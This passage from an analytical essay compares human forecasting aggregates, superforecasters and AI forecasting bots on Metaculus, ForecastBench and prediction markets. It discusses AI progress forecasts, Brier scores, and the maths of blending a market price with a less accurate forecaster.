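Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, took the opposite side that year in *Inadequate Equilibria*. He agrees that second-guessing the price of a heavily traded stock is usually hopeless, because anyone who finds an error can make money by correcting it, but many institutions lack that mechanism. His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was far too tight. The bank's leaders lost nothing personally if they were wrong, and critics who were right couldn't profit by correcting the policy. He takes the growth that followed a policy change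 as evidence that the critics were right. He thinks people should spend most of their effort on the question itself, bet on their conclusions and learn from the results, instead of asking whether they are entitled to an opinion.

Yudkowsky's test helps find places where an aggregate may be wrong. Small errors can survive on Metaculus because correcting them earns almost nothing, and in markets because of trading costs. But the test doesn't show who has found an error. An overconfident forecaster can also explain why the crowd's incentives are bad, which is why Lewis would want evidence that doesn't rely on the forecaster's own judgment. On questions that resolve quickly, a record of independent forecasts provides that evidence, so the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Lewis can be tested. Lewis has the stronger case where no record exists, because forecasters can't tell by feel whether they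 are right about the crowd.

### People who forecast AI progress

The community prediction has done better than chance on AI questions, which weakens the case for expecting an edge there. Across all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, its Brier score was 0.207, better than the baseline of 0.25. On 88 questions about quantities and dates, its error was 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly. Some critics called its record on AI "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237, but Metaculus replied that this score came from a subset of the questions.

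Metaculus also pointed out that some questions are hard for everyone. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. In a simulation that treated the community's probabilities on those 64 questions as exactly right, the community still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a good answer to the charge that the community knew nothing, but calibrated forecasts can still be vague. The critics have a stronger case against early forecasts. The community prediction's average Brier score was 0.240 on 21 AI questions six months before resolution, and 0.254 on 13 a year before.

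Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research output, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. In the 2022 tournament with superforecasters and domain experts, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress, and the experts assigned 24.6%. One of those outcomes was a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

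With the superforecasters' average as the aggregate, the experts' average as the independent forecast and w = 0.25, the rule gives about 12%. That is an improvement, but a larger w would have done better. Four results can't establish the right w, especially since all four depended on how quickly the same kind of AI system improved, which makes them closer to one observation than to four.

Someone who concluded in 2022 that the crowd is always too slow on AI would have had mixed results in AI Digest's survey for 2025:

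| Outcome by the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (hard math problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

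Forecasting higher than the crowd would have improved scores on revenue and Cybench but worsened them on SWE-bench and public concern. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

Some well-known forecasters did well in the survey. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a superforecaster, came 14th. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports that three of its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but this covers only staff who agreed to share their names. Wildeford is the better test because he already had a forecasting record. He came 20th in the 2022 Astral Codex Ten contest, and a year later 12th among entrants who could consult other forecasts. That is good evidence of skill, but beating most of the other respondents is easier than beating their median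 forecast.

Cotra placed third without foreseeing the year's biggest surprise. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she judged herself somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She then published forecasts for 2026, so anyone could have picked her in advance as a likely winner. One forecast was for the time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), that forecast already looked too low by early March.

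The crowds' forecasts were no better on a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80% success rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In late 2024 the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September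 2026. Todd himself had estimated a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

Todd's ranking explains who was right, but it would have been hard to use in early 2025, because a reader would have had to trust company leaders, who had an obvious interest in optimistic forecasts. Even people known for expecting fast progress were surprised. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November 2026 that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

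Forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, are even harder to judge. In November 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives this century. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the survey's panelists were predicting when most of them would agree that AGI exists.

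The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier twice during the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, everyone who wrote the later update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

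Changes like these show that forecasters are responding to evidence, but not whose forecast is best. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check calibration against, so nobody can yet calculate their w for AGI dates. Using a w from shorter-term questions is risky, because in the 2022 tournament short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks.

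## When AI forecasting systems beat the aggregate

An AI reported to have beaten human forecasters may have beaten an average member of the public, the community prediction, a market price, or a team of superforecasters or Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their strong records and pays to forecast. Wins over the community prediction or a market price matter most to someone deciding whether to defer, because people can look those numbers up.

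ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, illustrates how much these aggregates differ in accuracy. On 76 of its questions, taken from forecasting platforms, the median answer in a public survey had a Brier score of 0.104, compared with 0.097 for the market price and 0.074 for the superforecasters' median. The survey median combines about 49 people's answers per question, so it is harder to beat than an average member of the public.

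AI systems passed the public first. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the median public forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd on ForecastBench within a year. The best model still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081.

### Tests on past questions

The Center for AI Safety made an early claim to have beaten the Metaculus crowd when it released a bot called FiveThirtyNine in September 2024. On 177 past questions, the bot's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 87.7% and the crowd's for 87.0%, a difference of about one question. The bot also had the better Brier score, 0.093 against 0.095, but only after its developers recalibrated its forecasts. Before that it scored 0.100, worse than the crowd. The developers did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts,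 which might also have improved.

The other objection was that FiveThirtyNine might have had access to the answers. A fair test on past questions has to exclude information from after the forecast date. FiveThirtyNine looked up news articles, and search engines often get an article's date wrong, so its results could have included later articles. Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier AI forecaster, reported that the result did not hold up on a different set of questions.

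The hedge fund Bridgewater made a more careful attempt in November 2025. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten AI agents search the news separately and each give a probability. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements among the ten and runs further searches to settle them. It replaces their average with its own forecast only when it is highly confident in that forecast. A final step pushes the forecast away from 50%.

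They compared the system with market prices on two sets of questions, and also tested a weighted average of the two forecasts. These are the Brier scores:

| Question set | AIA Forecaster | Market price | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |

The system beat the market price on the 76 ForecastBench questions, but its instructions included that price. Without the price, the system scored 0.085, which was still better than the market. The second set contained 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded. The system forecast each market at five different dates, and its forecasts were less accurate than the market price.

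Alur and colleagues also addressed both objections to FiveThirtyNine. On a larger set of ForecastBench questions, their system stayed slightly ahead of the superforecasters' median even when they gave the superforecasters the recalibration that helped them most. They also had another AI model screen the search results for leaks, and estimated that 1.65% revealed later information. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with several suspicious results raised the error only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. However, the screening model missed 9 of 25 leaks in a sample they checked by hand, so the true effect could be larger.

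A live test avoids the problem. On 64 markets that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), but that is too few markets to tell whether the system was really better.

### How a less accurate forecaster can improve the market price

On the heavily traded markets, the blend gave about a third of the weight to the AI and two thirds to the market. It beat both, even though the AI was clearly the worse forecaster. This can happen when the two make their mistakes on different questions.

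Suppose two questions both resolve yes. The market gives them 90% and 40%, for an average Brier score of 0.185. An AI gives them 30% and 90% and scores 0.25. A blend with one third of the weight on the AI gives 70% and 57%, and scores 0.139. Blending makes the first forecast worse but improves the second by more.

An exact formula covers the general case. If $B_m$ and $B_a$ are the Brier scores of the market and the AI, w is the weight on the AI, and D is the average squared difference between their forecasts, then

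$$B_{\text{blend}} = (1-w)B_m + wB_a - w(1-w)D$$

The first two terms are a weighted average of the two scores. The last term is a bonus for disagreement. Some positive weight on the AI improves on the market whenever D is larger than $B_a - B_m$, and the best weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{B_a - B_m}{D}\right)$$

In Bridgewater's test, the AI's score was 0.015 worse than the market's, so blending in the AI's forecasts could improve on the market price if the two typically differed by more than about 12 percentage points. The blend's score of 0.106 implies a typical difference of about 21 points. The formula then gives the AI a best weight of about a third, matching the weight the researchers found by regression.

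The estimate of the AI's weight is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 47%. On the ForecastBench questions, the blended forecasts were slightly worse than the AI's own, probably because the AI's forecasts already reflected the price.

### Live contests against Pros

Metaculus runs a regular tournament for bots called FutureEval and has a team of ten Pro Forecasters answer some of the same questions. It hides the Pros' forecasts so bots cannot copy them. The bot team is made up of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compares the two results with a version of the peer score. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

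| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the Pros did. By spring 2026 that gap had almost disappeared. The Pros still did better on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

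*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, but this does not prove they were equal. In spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest lead. Individual Pros also kept an advantage over individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

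These contests do not include the community prediction as an opponent. Metaculus treats it as a separate baseline and considers the Pros a higher bar. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described Metaculus's own results for standard AI models, which run with a simple prompt and a news search. The best of these models were approaching the community prediction but were still well behind the Pros. Most of the bots in the FutureEval team are more elaborate systems. If the team's bots match the Pros, and the Pros beat the community prediction, the best bots probably beat it too. This comparison is indirect, though, because the two sets of results cover different questions.

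### The Metaculus Cup and trading profits

People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In the summer Cup, AI systems took the top two places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot called Laertes led and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he compared such results to exhibition matches and did not take them as proof that bots had caught up with people.

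He does not report the community prediction's score, so we can't tell from the Cup whether any bot beat the aggregate. It could have outscored every entrant, or several people and bots could have finished ahead of it.

Rank in the Cup also depends on how many questions an entrant answers, since points accumulate. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

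Trading profits are a more direct sign that a bot can beat market prices. Astral Codex Ten reports one founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A trader can choose to bet only when a price looks wrong, so a bot could make a large profit and still be less accurate than the market on most questions. Founders whose bots lost money are also less likely to talk about it. This founder did not expect to repeat his result, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar bots were now competing for the rest.

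Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded in July that the best bots and the best people were too close to separate. If forced to guess, he put bots slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. By November he had gone further, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. He cited ForecastBench and the Cup. He made an exception for AI progress, which both AI and human forecasters have underestimated. Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, were another weak area. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

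### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters' median. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. A test of whether it was more accurate than they were overall gave a p-value of 0.41, so the evidence fits a tie better than a win.

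The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024. The AI systems had answered later questions, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for difficulty that grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round for the fall. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, added that the superforecasters had made few updates and mostly worked alone instead of in their usual teams.

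Most entrants had also seen a market price. ForecastBench gives its tournament models the platform's forecast for each market question, usually from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had largely copied these forecasts. On 26 of 122 questions it submitted exactly the price it was given, and the median difference between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point. It could have done better by looking up the current price. The superforecasters had seen the old prices too, so the human score also measures how well people improved on market prices.

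In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) measured what 527 entrants added by comparing their forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these entrants, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. The comparison was demanding because the price on the due date (Brier score 0.077) was more accurate than the older price in the prompt (0.084).

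Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their Brier scores were better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017, and both differences were significant when tested separately. There is a reasonable case for testing them separately because others had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions.

ForecastBench also ran its own models with and without the market price. Dominus reports the results on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so these models would have done better by deferring to the market completely.

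A system that follows the market closely will match its accuracy without adding information. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions about as accurately as the market. According to its explanation for one meeting, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. In such cases, the AI forecast should not count as independent support for the market price.

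### When bots copy the crowd or each other

Metaculus tuned a GPT-4.1 bot's prompt against the community prediction, and the new prompt brought the bot's forecasts closer to the crowd's than the standard prompt did. But in live competition in fall 2025, the tuned bot averaged +2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, while the same model with the standard prompt averaged +4.71. This may be because some community predictions were out of date, so the tuning rewarded the bot for reproducing old opinions. The setback may not have lasted, since a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt came seventh among 65 of Metaculus's own bots in spring 2026.

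Combining many bots has not reliably improved the aggregate. In summer 2026, the team of ten that almost tied with the Pros scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Averaging a few bots did help in spring, when the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored about −2. Weak forecasters did not hurt the human crowds that Bosse studied.

Part of the problem is that AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. At the error correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found among three older models, the average of ten equally good models would still have 79% of a single model's error variance, and the average of 274 would have 77%. Newer models may be less alike, but when several forecast a football tournament in 2026, they agreed with each other far more often than they were right, and taking a majority vote did not improve accuracy. In a July 2026 study, a crowd of language models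 had about twice the market's Brier score.

Bots from different makers can depend on the same company's model. The ten highest-placed bots in Metaculus's spring survey all used versions of GPT-5, so a mistake in that model could affect all of them. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in that tournament, tried to reduce this risk by including xAI's Grok, whose errors correlated weakly with those of the other models he used.
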